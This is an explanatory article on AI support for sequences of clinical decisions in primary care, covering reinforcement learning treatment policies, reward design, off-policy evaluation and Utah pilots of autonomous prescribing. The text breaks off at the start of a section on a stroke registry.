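# AI support for sequences of clinical decisions in primary care: how it works, where it fails and who answers for it

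## Primary care as a chain of decisions

Primary care, which includes family doctors, general practices and community clinics, is the part of a health system that most patients reach first and return to most often. Doctors there usually handle a problem through a series of decisions. They choose which questions to ask, order a test, start a drug, read the test result weeks later, change the dose, and at some point decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Each step changes either what the doctor knows or the patient's condition before the next decision.

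Sequential decision support is software that advises on a series of decisions about one patient, where earlier decisions affect later ones. It is a branch of clinical decision support. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) defines clinical decision support systems as computer systems meant to influence a clinician's decisions about an individual patient at the time of deciding. ("Clinician" covers nurses and physiotherapists as well as doctors.) Some sequential systems fall outside that definition because they question the patient directly, and a clinician sees the exchange only afterwards or not at all.

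### Neighbouring tools

Most medical software that uses AI does something narrower. A risk score uses a patient's data at one moment to estimate a probability, such as the chance of a stroke in someone with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. *Generative artificial intelligence for general practice* lists this among the estimates that AI might improve. The clinician decides what to do about the result. An alert appears when one condition is met, such as a new prescription conflicting with an existing drug, and closes once the clinician accepts or dismisses it. AI triage sorts incoming patients by urgency. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Triage in Primary Care* that triage in primary care sets a priority and does not establish a diagnosis, so it covers only the first decision in the chain. The ambient scribe, a note-taking tool described in Straight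 Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, turns the conversation during a visit into a medical note. It makes no recommendations, but its note enters the record that later clinicians and software rely on.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* notes that when a system chooses a sequence of treatments, each output affects both the patient's future health and the remaining treatment options, which makes long-term effects harder to estimate than with a one-time prediction. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* adds that a static model produces one output for review, whereas an agent (software that carries out a task in several steps) can start a series of actions that lasts hours or days and change it based on interim results.

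There is little research on such systems in primary care. *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care*, a review of 61 studies, classed nine of them under clinical decision-making, and none of the nine had reached routine use. Nearly half of the 61 studies covered diagnosis and risk prediction. The word "sequential" can also be misleading. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, it refers to the order of reading within a single decision, in which the doctor examines the evidence before looking at the AI's output.

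### Four visits in one year

An invented patient, Mrs Pryce, illustrates the links. She is 58 and has type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and mildly reduced kidney function. She takes metformin for the diabetes and amlodipine for the blood pressure. Three blood test results matter in her case. HbA1c reflects average glucose over about three months. The estimated filtration rate shows how well the kidneys work, and values from 60 to 89 count as mildly reduced. Haemoglobin is low in anaemia.

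Her conditions are common. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) analysed 707,598 visits by somewhat older patients, aged 65 and over, at one American health system. Clinicians recorded high blood pressure at 50.9% of visits and diabetes at 35.3%.

| Visit | What the clinician has | Decisions | What the next visit inherits |
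|---|---|---|---|
| January, first doctor | Some weeks of tiredness; blood pressure 152/90; filtration 68 | Ask about sleep, mood and bleeding; order HbA1c, urine albumin and a blood count; start ramipril for blood pressure; recheck kidneys and potassium in two weeks | A normal haemoglobin of 13.1; a urine result; a kidney reading taken on ramipril |
| April, nurse practitioner | HbA1c 8.1%; raised albumin in the urine; filtration 63; potassium normal; blood pressure 144/86 | Accept the small fall in filtration as an effect of ramipril; raise the dose and repeat the blood tests; add empagliflozin, which lowers glucose and protects the kidneys | Two drugs that can each lower filtration slightly without doing harm |
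| August, second doctor | HbA1c 7.3%; filtration 51; a sore knee | Ask what she takes for the knee (ibuprofen, from a pharmacy); stop it; leave the prescribed drugs alone; repeat the kidney test in two weeks | A reading that shows whether ibuprofen was the cause |
| December, first doctor | Filtration 62; tired again; 4 kg lighter; haemoglobin 11.0 | Order iron and vitamin B12 tests; refer for bowel investigation or wait; tell her what should bring her back sooner | A referral under way, or a recheck that someone has to remember |

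The August question about painkillers was important because ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, particularly alongside a drug like ramipril. If the doctor had not asked, the fall to 51 would have looked like worsening disease or a side effect of the prescriptions. The doctor could then reasonably have stopped ramipril or empagliflozin, removing a drug that protects her kidneys while she kept taking the ibuprofen that was damaging them.

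The January blood count comes back normal and seems to add nothing until December, when it lets the doctor recognize 11.0 as a drop of two points within a year. Without the earlier result, the low value might have been years old. If a clinician or a program had left the test out in January, the omission would have caused no visible trouble for eleven months. The April prescription also affects how the doctor interprets later findings. Empagliflozin itself causes some weight loss, so it could be a harmless explanation for the missing 4 kg, but that explanation may be wrong.

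### State, action, policy and trajectory

Engineers use the word "state" for the information the system is given about the patient when a decision is made. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review of work in intensive care, treats the state as the patient's condition itself, including fixed traits such as age and changing measurements such as laboratory results. In primary care, it is useful to distinguish the state from the patient's condition. Mrs Pryce's ibuprofen use is part of her condition all summer, but it is missing from the state until somebody asks about it and records the answer.

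An action is anything the system can recommend: a drug, a test, a question, a referral, or waiting until a set date. A policy gives a recommended action for each state. Printed guidelines contain simple policies, such as "if blood pressure is still above the target on this dose, raise the dose". A learned policy does the same job with far more inputs, usually without a readable rule.

A trajectory is the ordered series of decisions made about one patient. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited AI systems on hospital admissions and written case vignettes. It adds the condition that each decision may draw only on the evidence available by then, which matters for judging the systems fairly. The systems also received their own earlier decisions as input, as a system following Mrs Pryce from January to December would.

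Two types of AI system produce this kind of advice. The first learns a treatment policy from past patients' records, usually by reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to maximise the total reward over a sequence of decisions. The reward is a number that stands in for a good outcome. The resulting policy is a dynamic treatment regime, a set of decision rules for each stage of a chronic disease (*Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, 2024). Sun, Bee and colleagues (2021) applied the method to type 2 diabetes, Mrs Pryce's main condition, in *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*. The second type uses a large language model, which is trained on text and can read and write free text such as clinical notes and advice. Given the notes of earlier visits, it can comment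 on a plan, draft one or question the patient.

### What sets primary care apart

Patients come to primary care early in an illness, often with symptoms that have many possible causes. Mrs Pryce's tiredness in January might come from poor sleep, low mood, high glucose, anaemia or early cancer, and in many such patients clinicians never find a cause. Streiffer and colleagues note that primary care clinicians make many decisions without a definitive diagnosis, across hundreds or even thousands of possible conditions. This also makes software harder to train and evaluate, because there is often no confirmed diagnosis to train it on or check its answers against.

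Serious disease is also rare in primary care, so the same tool gives a larger share of false flags there than in hospital. Suppose a tool flags 90% of patients who have a serious disease and 10% of those who do not. Among 2,000 hospital patients, one in five of whom has the disease, it flags 360 true cases and 160 false ones, so a flag is right about 69% of the time. Among 2,000 primary care patients, one in 200 of whom has it, the tool flags 9 true cases and 199 false ones, so a flag is right about 4% of the time. It misses the tenth patient with the disease, who goes home reassured. Clinicians who see about 22 false flags for every true one may well start to ignore them.

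Rare diagnoses and orders also give a model few examples to learn from. In the 104,799 visits on which Streiffer and colleagues tested their model, most of the diagnoses and orders appeared fewer than 25 times. They also cite evidence that most diagnostic errors involve overlooked common diseases, so a system that was good only at rare diagnoses would miss many of these errors.

Mrs Pryce also has several conditions, and each of her drugs acts on more than one of them. A drug for one condition can affect the measurement that clinicians use to monitor another. A recommendation that is sound for her diabetes alone may be wrong for her kidneys.

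Visits in primary care are far apart. Mrs Pryce goes three or four months between appointments, whereas in the hospital admissions that Chen and colleagues replayed, each later day that brought new results was a new decision point, so a poor choice could come to light quickly. Routine renewals can lengthen the gap between appointments, since renewing a prescription is itself a decision to continue treatment unchanged. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to a scheme for automatic renewals, warning that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years.

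Three clinicians see Mrs Pryce during the year and share one record. Clinicians tend to record what they did more reliably than why. The nurse practitioner expected filtration to dip a little after April, but the doctor in August knows this only if the nurse wrote it down or the doctor asks. Software that reads the record can't ask the nurse, so it has only what was written down.

Under these conditions clinicians rely on being able to review their decisions later. Safety-netting means telling a patient what to watch for and when to return, and arranging follow-up in case the first judgement was wrong. It also includes following up test results. The kidney test two weeks after starting ramipril protects Mrs Pryce only if someone orders it, she attends, someone reads the result and someone acts on it. Missing any of these steps is an error of omission, a failure to recommend or do something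 the patient needed. Such errors are hard to find afterwards because a missed action often leaves no entry in the record.

All this limits how far evidence from hospitals applies to primary care. Of the 22 published studies of AI triage that Alamoudi and colleagues sorted by setting, none used real patient data from primary care. Nineteen used such data from emergency departments or hospitals, and the other three used vignettes or interviews in primary care.

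### How much the software may do alone

Papers classify AI autonomy in different ways. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels, from an assistant that answers queries to a system that runs a whole workflow with minimal oversight. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a scale from 0, where AI has no role, to 5, where no human takes part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the role left to the person, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For primary care, four working arrangements are enough.

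The most modest use of AI is to check a clinician's plan. AI Consult, which clinics in Kenya have tried in live practice, comments on decisions the clinician has already drafted. NHS primary care staff in *‘In the Midst of Every Crisis, Lies Great Opportunity’* said they wanted roughly this, a "nudge" to check whether they had considered something else.

Software can instead propose the plan. Streiffer and colleagues built a model that takes a patient's symptoms and the past twelve months of records, and lists the diagnoses and orders that fellow clinicians would probably enter. Ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 visits without knowing whether a list came from the software or from the clinician who saw the patient. The average number of diagnoses they disagreed with per visit differed by less than one between the two sources, but the test could not show the same for orders. The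 clinicians reviewed only charts, one visit at a time, and the model had not yet entered practice.

In a third arrangement, called asynchronous oversight, the software talks to the patient and a clinician reviews its work before anything takes effect. Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic is an example. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a chatbot that confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and then renews the drug or passes the patient to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the chatbot from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled drugs. Doctors were still reviewing the cases seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside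 Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although some press reports have prematurely described the renewals as free of human oversight.

The furthest step is to let the software act alone within limits. Another Utah pilot, run by Nolla Health, began offering new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% once a month. A third pilot, August AI, comes closer to Mrs Pryce's needs. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), it may renew long-term drugs for stable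 adults but may not start a drug or change a dose. Review takes place before the refill at first, and after it in later phases.

These pilots move a system from one level to the next by changing who checks its work and when, and the software can stay the same. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the AI was already "doing all the work" while doctors reviewed it, and the company's second phase would cut that review to a 10% sample. Such arrangements are new. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, an interview study from February 2026, found no fully autonomous systems in clinical care and found that most products sold as "agentic" were assistants under firm human control.

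One system may also work at several levels at once. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends deciding in advance which actions an agent may carry out automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which it must escalate, based on the harm a mistake could do. For Mrs Pryce, software might automatically detect that the two-week kidney test never happened. Raising the ramipril dose would need a clinician's approval, and a filtration rate of 51 should go to a doctor the same day.

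## Treatment policies learned from patient records

A doctor can see within months whether a diabetes drug has lowered a patient's glucose, but it may take years to see whether the drug has prevented a stroke. Reinforcement learning deals with this delay by crediting early decisions with results that come much later. Developers can't let untested software experiment on patients, so they train it on records of what clinicians have already done, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

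### From records to a policy

Developers first divide each patient's record into steps, usually one for each visit or blood test. Each step contains the patient's state, the clinician's action, a reward based on what happened next, and the patient's state at the following step. For example, the reward for a prescription in April might be calculated from the HbA1c measured in August.

The software then adds up the rewards in the sequence, giving later ones less weight. The total is the discounted return:

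G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

G is the return, r₁ is the reward that follows the present decision, r₂ is the reward that follows the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 0, the return depends almost entirely on the next result, but when it is close to 1, a stroke far in the future counts nearly as much as the next blood test. Suppose three visits earn rewards of -1, -1 and +5, and γ is 0.9. The return from the first visit is -1 + (0.9 × -1) + (0.9² × 5) = 2.15, so the good result at the third visit outweighs the two poor ones before it.

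The value function Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best action at every later step. Once the software has these estimates, the policy is to recommend the action with the highest Q in the patient's current state. Q-learning finds the estimates by applying the same calculation, the Bellman update, to the recorded steps over and over. Oh, Lee and Park (2022), in *Precision Medicine for Hypertension Patients with Type 2 Diabetes via Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

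Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γ × max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)

Here t is the step number, sₜ, aₜ and rₜ are the state, action and reward at that step, and sₜ₊₁ is the next state. a′ stands for any action possible in that state, and "max" means the highest current estimate among those actions. The arrow means that the result replaces the old estimate. Many programs move the old estimate only part of the way towards the result, so that one unusual patient does not erase what the program learned from the others.

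The update carries information backwards one step at a time. The table shows this for the three visits above, with only one possible action in each state and every estimate starting at zero.

| Pass through the records | Q at visit 1 | Q at visit 2 | Q at visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | -1 | -1 | 5 |
| Second | -1 - 0.9 = -1.9 | -1 + 4.5 = 3.5 | 5 |
| Third | -1 + 3.15 = 2.15 | 3.5 | 5 |

After one pass, the decision at visit 1 looks poor because its estimated value counts only the immediate result. By the third pass, the estimate also includes the good outcome at visit 3 and equals the full return.

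When there are few enough states, the estimates fit in a table. Oh and colleagues sorted 14,934 Korean patients with high blood pressure and diabetes into 108 states, using two or three bands each for age, time since diagnosis, blood pressure and body mass index, plus whether they had complications. With 14 drugs and drug combinations, the table holds 1,512 values of Q. Such a table is easy to inspect, but every patient in the same state gets the same advice, and patients with body mass indexes of 26 and 45 both count as overweight.

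Some research uses the name reinforcement learning for a single decision. In *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang (2025) trained a model to prescribe lifestyle changes using one-time survey profiles of 119,555 people. The model picks one prescription and receives one reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero, so it cannot learn how this month's advice affects next year's choices.

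### The SingHealth diabetes model

In 2021, Sun and colleagues published a type 2 diabetes model, an early and well-documented attempt to learn treatment sequences from outpatient records. The data came from the diabetes registry of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public health providers, and covered 189,520 patients and about 6.4 million outpatient visits from 2013 to 2018. SingHealth runs hospitals and specialist centres as well as eight primary care clinics, so the model did not learn from primary care alone. The researchers built it with data from 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 20%.

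The state at each visit is a list of 49 numbers covering demographics, medical history, disease risks, current drugs, laboratory results and physical measurements. When a measurement was missing, the researchers used the patient's most recent value from the past year or, if there was none, the median for all patients. For example, a patient with no cholesterol result from the past year was assigned the median cholesterol.

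The glucose model's actions are changes from the previous prescription. It can leave treatment alone, raise or lower a dose, add one of seven classes of drug, or move the patient to one of three insulin regimens. That makes 13 actions, although the network is described as having 14 outputs. Dose changes cover only metformin and two types of insulin. The model has no action for stopping a drug, ordering a test, referring the patient or choosing the date of the next visit, so it handles only part of the sequence of decisions in primary care.

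The 49 numbers in the state have too many possible combinations to list in a table, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate Q. The network takes in the state and gives a value for each action. Training adjusts the network until its estimates agree with the right-hand side of the Bellman update. The "max" in that update tends to pick actions whose values are too high by chance, especially actions that clinicians rarely took. To limit this, the researchers used two copies of the network, one to choose the next action and the other to score it, and added a penalty for unexpectedly large values.

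### Guideline rules as limits

A separate set of rules, which the researchers wrote from clinical guidelines and expert experience, selects the candidate drugs. The network then ranks only those drugs by expected return. One rule prevents an increase in metformin when the patient's kidney filtration rate is below 45. Another recommends stopping metformin when the rate is below 30, which partly makes up for the missing "stop" action.

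This arrangement blocks some dangerous errors however high the network's estimate is. If the records happened to make high doses of metformin look good in patients with failing kidneys, the rule would exclude them. But a rule can use only what is in the state, so it could not have allowed for Mrs Pryce's ibuprofen before someone recorded it. Sun and colleagues also say that both parts of the system need regular revision as guidelines change and new types of drug appear.

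It also matters whether the limits apply during training. In Sun and colleagues' description, the "max" covers every action, so the value of a drug today may depend on a later step that the rules would forbid. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by restricting the "max" to actions that are available in the next state. It defines availability by whether staff and patients are likely to carry an action out, but developers could apply safety rules in the same way.

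### What the reward counts

For glucose treatment, Sun and colleagues calculate the reward after each visit from three parts:

- HbA1c three to six months later: +1 if it is under 7%, -1 if it is over.
- Hypoglycaemia, meaning dangerously low glucose, within six months: -2.
- At the patient's last recorded visit only: +4 if there have been no complications or death, -4 if there have.

The discount factor is 0.9. The +5 in the earlier example is the reward for a last visit with HbA1c under 7% and no complications.

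These numbers reflect medical judgements that are easy to miss. Lowering HbA1c from just above 7% to just below it adds two points, the same amount that an episode of hypoglycaemia subtracts. The study counted only episodes that led to a hospital admission, so an admission for low glucose in effect counts as no worse than missing the HbA1c target once.

The formula also treats the HbA1c target as all or nothing, so results of 7.1% and 11% both score -1. When Mrs Pryce's HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.3% on empagliflozin, the formula would have given the same -1 as if it had risen to 9%. The formula would count any protection for her kidneys only through the complications term at her last recorded visit.

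That final term shrinks quickly because the discount applies at each visit. The difference between ending with and without complications is eight points. For a patient with 20 visits still ahead, the discount is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12, so the difference is worth about one point today, half as much as getting the next HbA1c under 7%. The model takes long-term harm into account, but that harm may have little influence on the current prescription for a patient who attends often.

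The formula also leaves out the trouble of taking extra tablets and injections, and a patient's wish to avoid insulin. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that records rarely show when a doctor repeated a prescription because the patient was reluctant to change it. They applied the 7% target to everyone, though they note that older patients and those with repeated hypoglycaemia may need a looser one. A low HbA1c therefore earns the same point for a frail 85-year-old who lives alone as for a healthy 50-year-old, even though the danger of a fall from low glucose is much greater for the older patient.

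Changing one weight can reverse the advice. For example, a patient may be choosing between a sulfonylurea, an older type of diabetes drug that can lower glucose too much, and a DPP-4 inhibitor, which rarely does. The chances in this table are invented, and the calculation ignores later visits.

| | Sulfonylurea | DPP-4 inhibitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HbA1c under 7% | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of admission for hypoglycaemia | 3% | 0.5% |
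| Expected reward if hypoglycaemia costs 2 | 0.20 - 0.06 = 0.14 | 0 - 0.01 = -0.01 |
| Expected reward if hypoglycaemia costs 10 | 0.20 - 0.30 = -0.10 | 0 - 0.05 = -0.05 |

The sulfonylurea scores higher with the published weight of 2, but the DPP-4 inhibitor scores higher with a weight of 10, even though the patient and the evidence about the drugs are the same. More data would not settle which weight is right, because that depends on how bad a hospital admission is compared with a missed target.

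Oh and colleagues used a reward that, unlike the SingHealth formula, includes the cost of treatment. It starts with a sum of money for a year in good health, reduces it by a fraction for each of complications, age, length of illness, blood pressure and weight, and subtracts the cost of the drugs. Because the fractions multiply, the same fall in blood pressure is worth less in a patient whose reward is already reduced for age or complications, even though the drug costs the same.

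### Agreement with physicians

Sun and colleagues tested the model by comparing its first choice with what physicians had prescribed. The two matched at 43.3% of visits for glucose drugs, 51.3% for blood pressure drugs and 58.9% for lipid drugs. No physician saw the model's advice, so a match means only that the physician had independently chosen the same class of drug.

For glucose, the overall figure hides a large difference between patients. The study also reported the results by HbA1c at the time of the visit, for the 178,489 visits with a later HbA1c result:

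| HbA1c at the visit | Visits where model and physician agreed | Under 7% three to six months later, if they agreed | Under 7% three to six months later, if they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7% | 91% | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| 7 to 9% | 16% | 27.2% | 21.4% |
| Over 9% | 19% | 14.5% | 6.4% |

The model's recommendations nearly always matched physicians' choices when the patient was already at the target, but matched them less than one time in five when glucose was too high and treatment was most likely to need changing. The model tended to recommend more drugs and more insulin than the physicians prescribed. Sun and colleagues suggest that active treatment may produce better results in these patients, but also that the records lack some of the reasons for physicians' choices. The reward may also contribute to the difference, since it includes no penalty for adding a drug.

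Across all these visits, HbA1c was later under 7% after 61% of visits where the prescription matched, compared with 22% where it did not. Most of that gap arose because patients whose prescriptions matched already had much lower HbA1c. After adjustment for this and other recorded differences, the odds of reaching the target were 1.73 times as high when the prescription matched. The corresponding figures were 1.26 for blood pressure and 1.28 for lipids, and there was no clear difference in hypoglycaemia. Patients whose prescriptions matched more often over the years also had fewer complications and deaths, although for stroke the link was statistically clear only for lipid treatment.

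These are associations, and Sun and colleagues say their study cannot show that following the model caused the better results. Physicians may have departed from the model's choice in patients who were harder to treat for reasons missing from the record. The short-term test also used the same 7% target that the model was trained to reach, so it did not measure anything the reward leaves out.

Agreement figures are hard to compare between studies. Oh and colleagues report 85% agreement for men and 81% for women, far above the SingHealth figures. But they measured agreement as the share of the 108 states in which the model's choice matched the most common prescription. A state with thousands of patients counts as much as one with ten, and the comparison ignores prescriptions that differed from the most common one.

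### Duramax and lipid treatment

*Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* (2025) presents Duramax, a system for choosing drugs that lower cholesterol and other blood fats in people who have not had cardiovascular disease. It learned from records of more than 3.6 million months of treatment, involving over 200 drugs and combinations, from Hong Kong's public health service, which runs hospitals and general outpatient clinics. The preprint explains the method in detail.

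The developers began by measuring how patients' lipids responded to treatment. After patients started a drug, their median LDL cholesterol, the type that these drugs mainly target, fell sharply from 3.2 to 2.2 mmol/L, then drifted down to about 2.0 over five years. Because continuing a drug has a different effect from starting it, the developers distinguished between taking no drug, starting one, continuing it and stopping it. They also copied the usual timing of follow-up, with a median of four months to the next lipid test for patients who started treatment and 12 months for those who took no drug.

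The state is a single score for cardiovascular risk. The developers calculated it from ten risk factors, including age, sex, diabetes, kidney disease and cholesterol, and divided it into 200 levels. A second set of 200 levels covers patients who have already taken a lipid drug. Diabetes adds about as much to the score as an extra 2.4 mmol/L of LDL cholesterol. A single score makes the advice easier to explain, but two patients with the same score may be at risk for quite different reasons.

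Q-learning goes straight from the recorded steps to values. Duramax first builds a model of what happens to patients, by counting how often those in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. It then calculates the value of an action as an average over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R + γV(s′)]

T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, R is the reward for that move, and V(s′) is the expected return from the new state onwards. Σ means summing over all possible next states. The program starts with a random policy, calculates these values, changes each state's action to the best one, and repeats until nothing changes. The developers left out any move that occurred fewer than 20 times in the records. This keeps Duramax close to what clinicians commonly do, so a poor practice could remain if it is common. The SingHealth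 model's rules instead keep it within what guidelines allow.

The reward is +100 if the patient has no cardiovascular disease within a year of the final state, -100 if the patient does, and -1 for each step of treatment with a lipid drug. The discount factor is 0.99, so an event 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its weight. The two endings are 200 points apart, so, ignoring discounting, one step of treatment is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good ending by more than half a percentage point. With a penalty of 5 per step, the threshold would be 2.5 percentage points. The developers set the penalties by hand after looking at the policies that different values produced.

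Duramax recommends treatment often, which is unsurprising given how small the penalty for treating is. Among patients in the development data who were not yet on a lipid drug, clinicians started treatment in 4% of cases, while Duramax recommended starting in 48%. Some patients may have refused treatment because they feared side effects, which the records would not show. The flat penalty is also the same for a low dose as for a high one, and for a drug that suits the patient as for one that causes muscle pain.

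The developers validated the policy on 454,361 patients from other parts of Hong Kong, with more than 29.7 million months of treatment. Off-policy evaluation, based on old records, estimated Duramax's value at 93 points on the reward scale, against 68 for the clinicians' actual decisions. Leaving aside discounting and the small drug penalties, 68 corresponds to about 16% of patients developing cardiovascular disease, close to the 15.1% who did. A value of 93 would correspond to about 3.5%. Changes in lipid prescriptions alone are very unlikely to prevent more than three-quarters of cases, so the gap probably exaggerates the benefit.

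The other main result, also only an association, is much smaller. The study's abstract reports that cardiovascular risk was 6% lower when clinicians' decisions matched Duramax's suggestions, but does not state whether that figure is relative or absolute.

The selection of patients also limits how far the results apply to primary care. The developers excluded people whose lipid tests were more than two years or less than a month apart, and people whose prescriptions covered only part of the time between tests. These exclusions made the sequences easier to interpret, but they removed many patients who attend irregularly or take their tablets intermittently, and family doctors see such patients every day.

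### Systems from 2026

Singh and colleagues, writing for the company Altitude, argue that chronic disease suits reinforcement learning better than intensive care does, because patients have many decision points and regular measurements. Their design separates clinical actions, such as raising a dose, from practical ones, such as booking a visit or calling a patient who missed one. The reward gives points for a first meaningful improvement, for an intermediate milestone and for reaching control, and it subtracts a penalty for each action that includes the burden on patient and clinician. They based the size of the points on an American Medicare payment scheme, so the software would be optimized for roughly the same results that Medicare pays for.

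Singh and colleagues tested the approach on simulated patients with diabetes or high blood pressure, using simulated clinicians of varying skill. In the best version, which gave more weight to the records of clinicians with better results, 42% of diabetes patients reached control, compared with 27% under the simulated clinicians. But this version rewarded only the final result, whereas the reward they proposed also gives points for early progress. With the proposed reward and the same weighting, 17% reached control, fewer than under the simulated clinicians. They think the points for early progress left the software too little incentive to pursue full control. The developers had also built the differences in skill into the simulation, and the software could judge each type of clinician from hundreds of patients, far more than a real family doctor would supply.

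*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends when patients with type 1 diabetes should take insulin or eat carbohydrate between visits, and how much. It uses a model of each patient's glucose, trained on data from a continuous monitor. Few patients with type 2 diabetes in primary care have glucose measurements that frequent.

None of the systems described here has been tested prospectively in primary care, with clinicians seeing the advice as they prescribe and researchers tracking patients' outcomes. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* treats such testing as a requirement before deployment. Sun and colleagues proposed a pilot in clinical practice in 2021, and Duramax's developers call prospective trials essential before widespread use.

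## Why good results on past records can mislead

Duramax scored far higher than Hong Kong's clinicians, but none of the patients in that comparison had received its advice. A record shows what happened after the treatment a clinician chose, not what would have happened after a different one. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new policy would perform, using records of decisions made under another policy. The field depends on this method. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that 45 had evaluated their policies only on past data, while three had run a prospective trial in people.

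### How a few patients come to carry the estimate

Importance sampling looks for patients whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done, and counts those patients more heavily. At a single decision, a patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that clinicians would choose it for such a patient. Over several visits, the ratios multiply:

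w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

Here π(a | s) is the new policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and μ(a | s) is the clinicians' probability. The estimated value of the new policy is then the weighted average

V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

where n is the number of patients, and wᵢ and Gᵢ are the weight and the return for patient i.

Suppose clinicians raise the dose of a blood pressure drug at 20% of visits and the new policy would raise it at 80%. A visit with a raised dose has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a visit without one has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The table shows what to expect from 10,000 similar patients with four visits each.

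| Visits with a raised dose | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1,536 | 1 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 41.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 41.0% |

Sixteen people account for 41% of the total weight. If one more of them has a stroke, the predicted stroke rate under the new policy rises by 2.6 percentage points.

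The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are the same. In this example it is about 3,100 after one visit and about 90 after four visits, so by the fourth visit the 10,000 records provide roughly as much information as 90 patients who had followed the new policy.

Researchers also have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities from the same records, because nobody wrote them down. Even knowing them exactly may not be enough. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that an evaluation can become impossible when the data merge patients who need different weights. Suppose the data include a risk score but not whether a patient has diabetes, and clinicians give a statin to 80% of people with diabetes at a certain score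 but to 20% of the others with that score. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, an evaluator would need to give each treated patient with diabetes a weight of 1.25 and each of the other treated patients a weight of 5. An evaluator who can't tell the two groups apart can't assign these weights, and more records with the same gap would not help.

Fitted Q-evaluation does not use weights. It repeats the Bellman update but replaces the "max" with the action that the new policy would choose, so it estimates the value of that fixed policy. Its estimates are steadier than weighted ones, but where clinicians rarely made the new policy's choice, the estimate depends on how the model extrapolates from other patients.

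### Reasons missing from the record

Both methods can fail through confounding by indication, the distortion that arises when doctors treat sicker patients differently. Suppose 1,000 patients have blood pressure that is too high on one drug. Half are frail, which their doctors can see but the software's state does not record. Doctors add a second drug for most of the sturdy patients and few of the frail ones. Suppose also that the second drug has no effect on hospital admissions.

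| | Second drug added | Second drug not added |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy patients | 400, with 20 admitted | 100, with 5 admitted |
| Frail patients | 100, with 20 admitted | 400, with 80 admitted |
| All patients | 500, with 40 admitted (8%) | 500, with 85 admitted (17%) |

The drug appears to halve admissions. Importance sampling does not correct the mistake, because it cannot distinguish between the 1,000 patients and gives every treated patient the same weight of 2. It predicts that treating everyone would reduce admissions from 12.5% to 8%, when they would stay at 12.5%. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. A policy trained on these records would recommend the second drug for frail patients too, some of whom would become dizzy and fall.

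Past records can also make a treatment look more harmful than it is. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a naive program may identify a drug as a cause of death simply because doctors do not prescribe it to healthy people.

### A benefit that faded in a stroke registry

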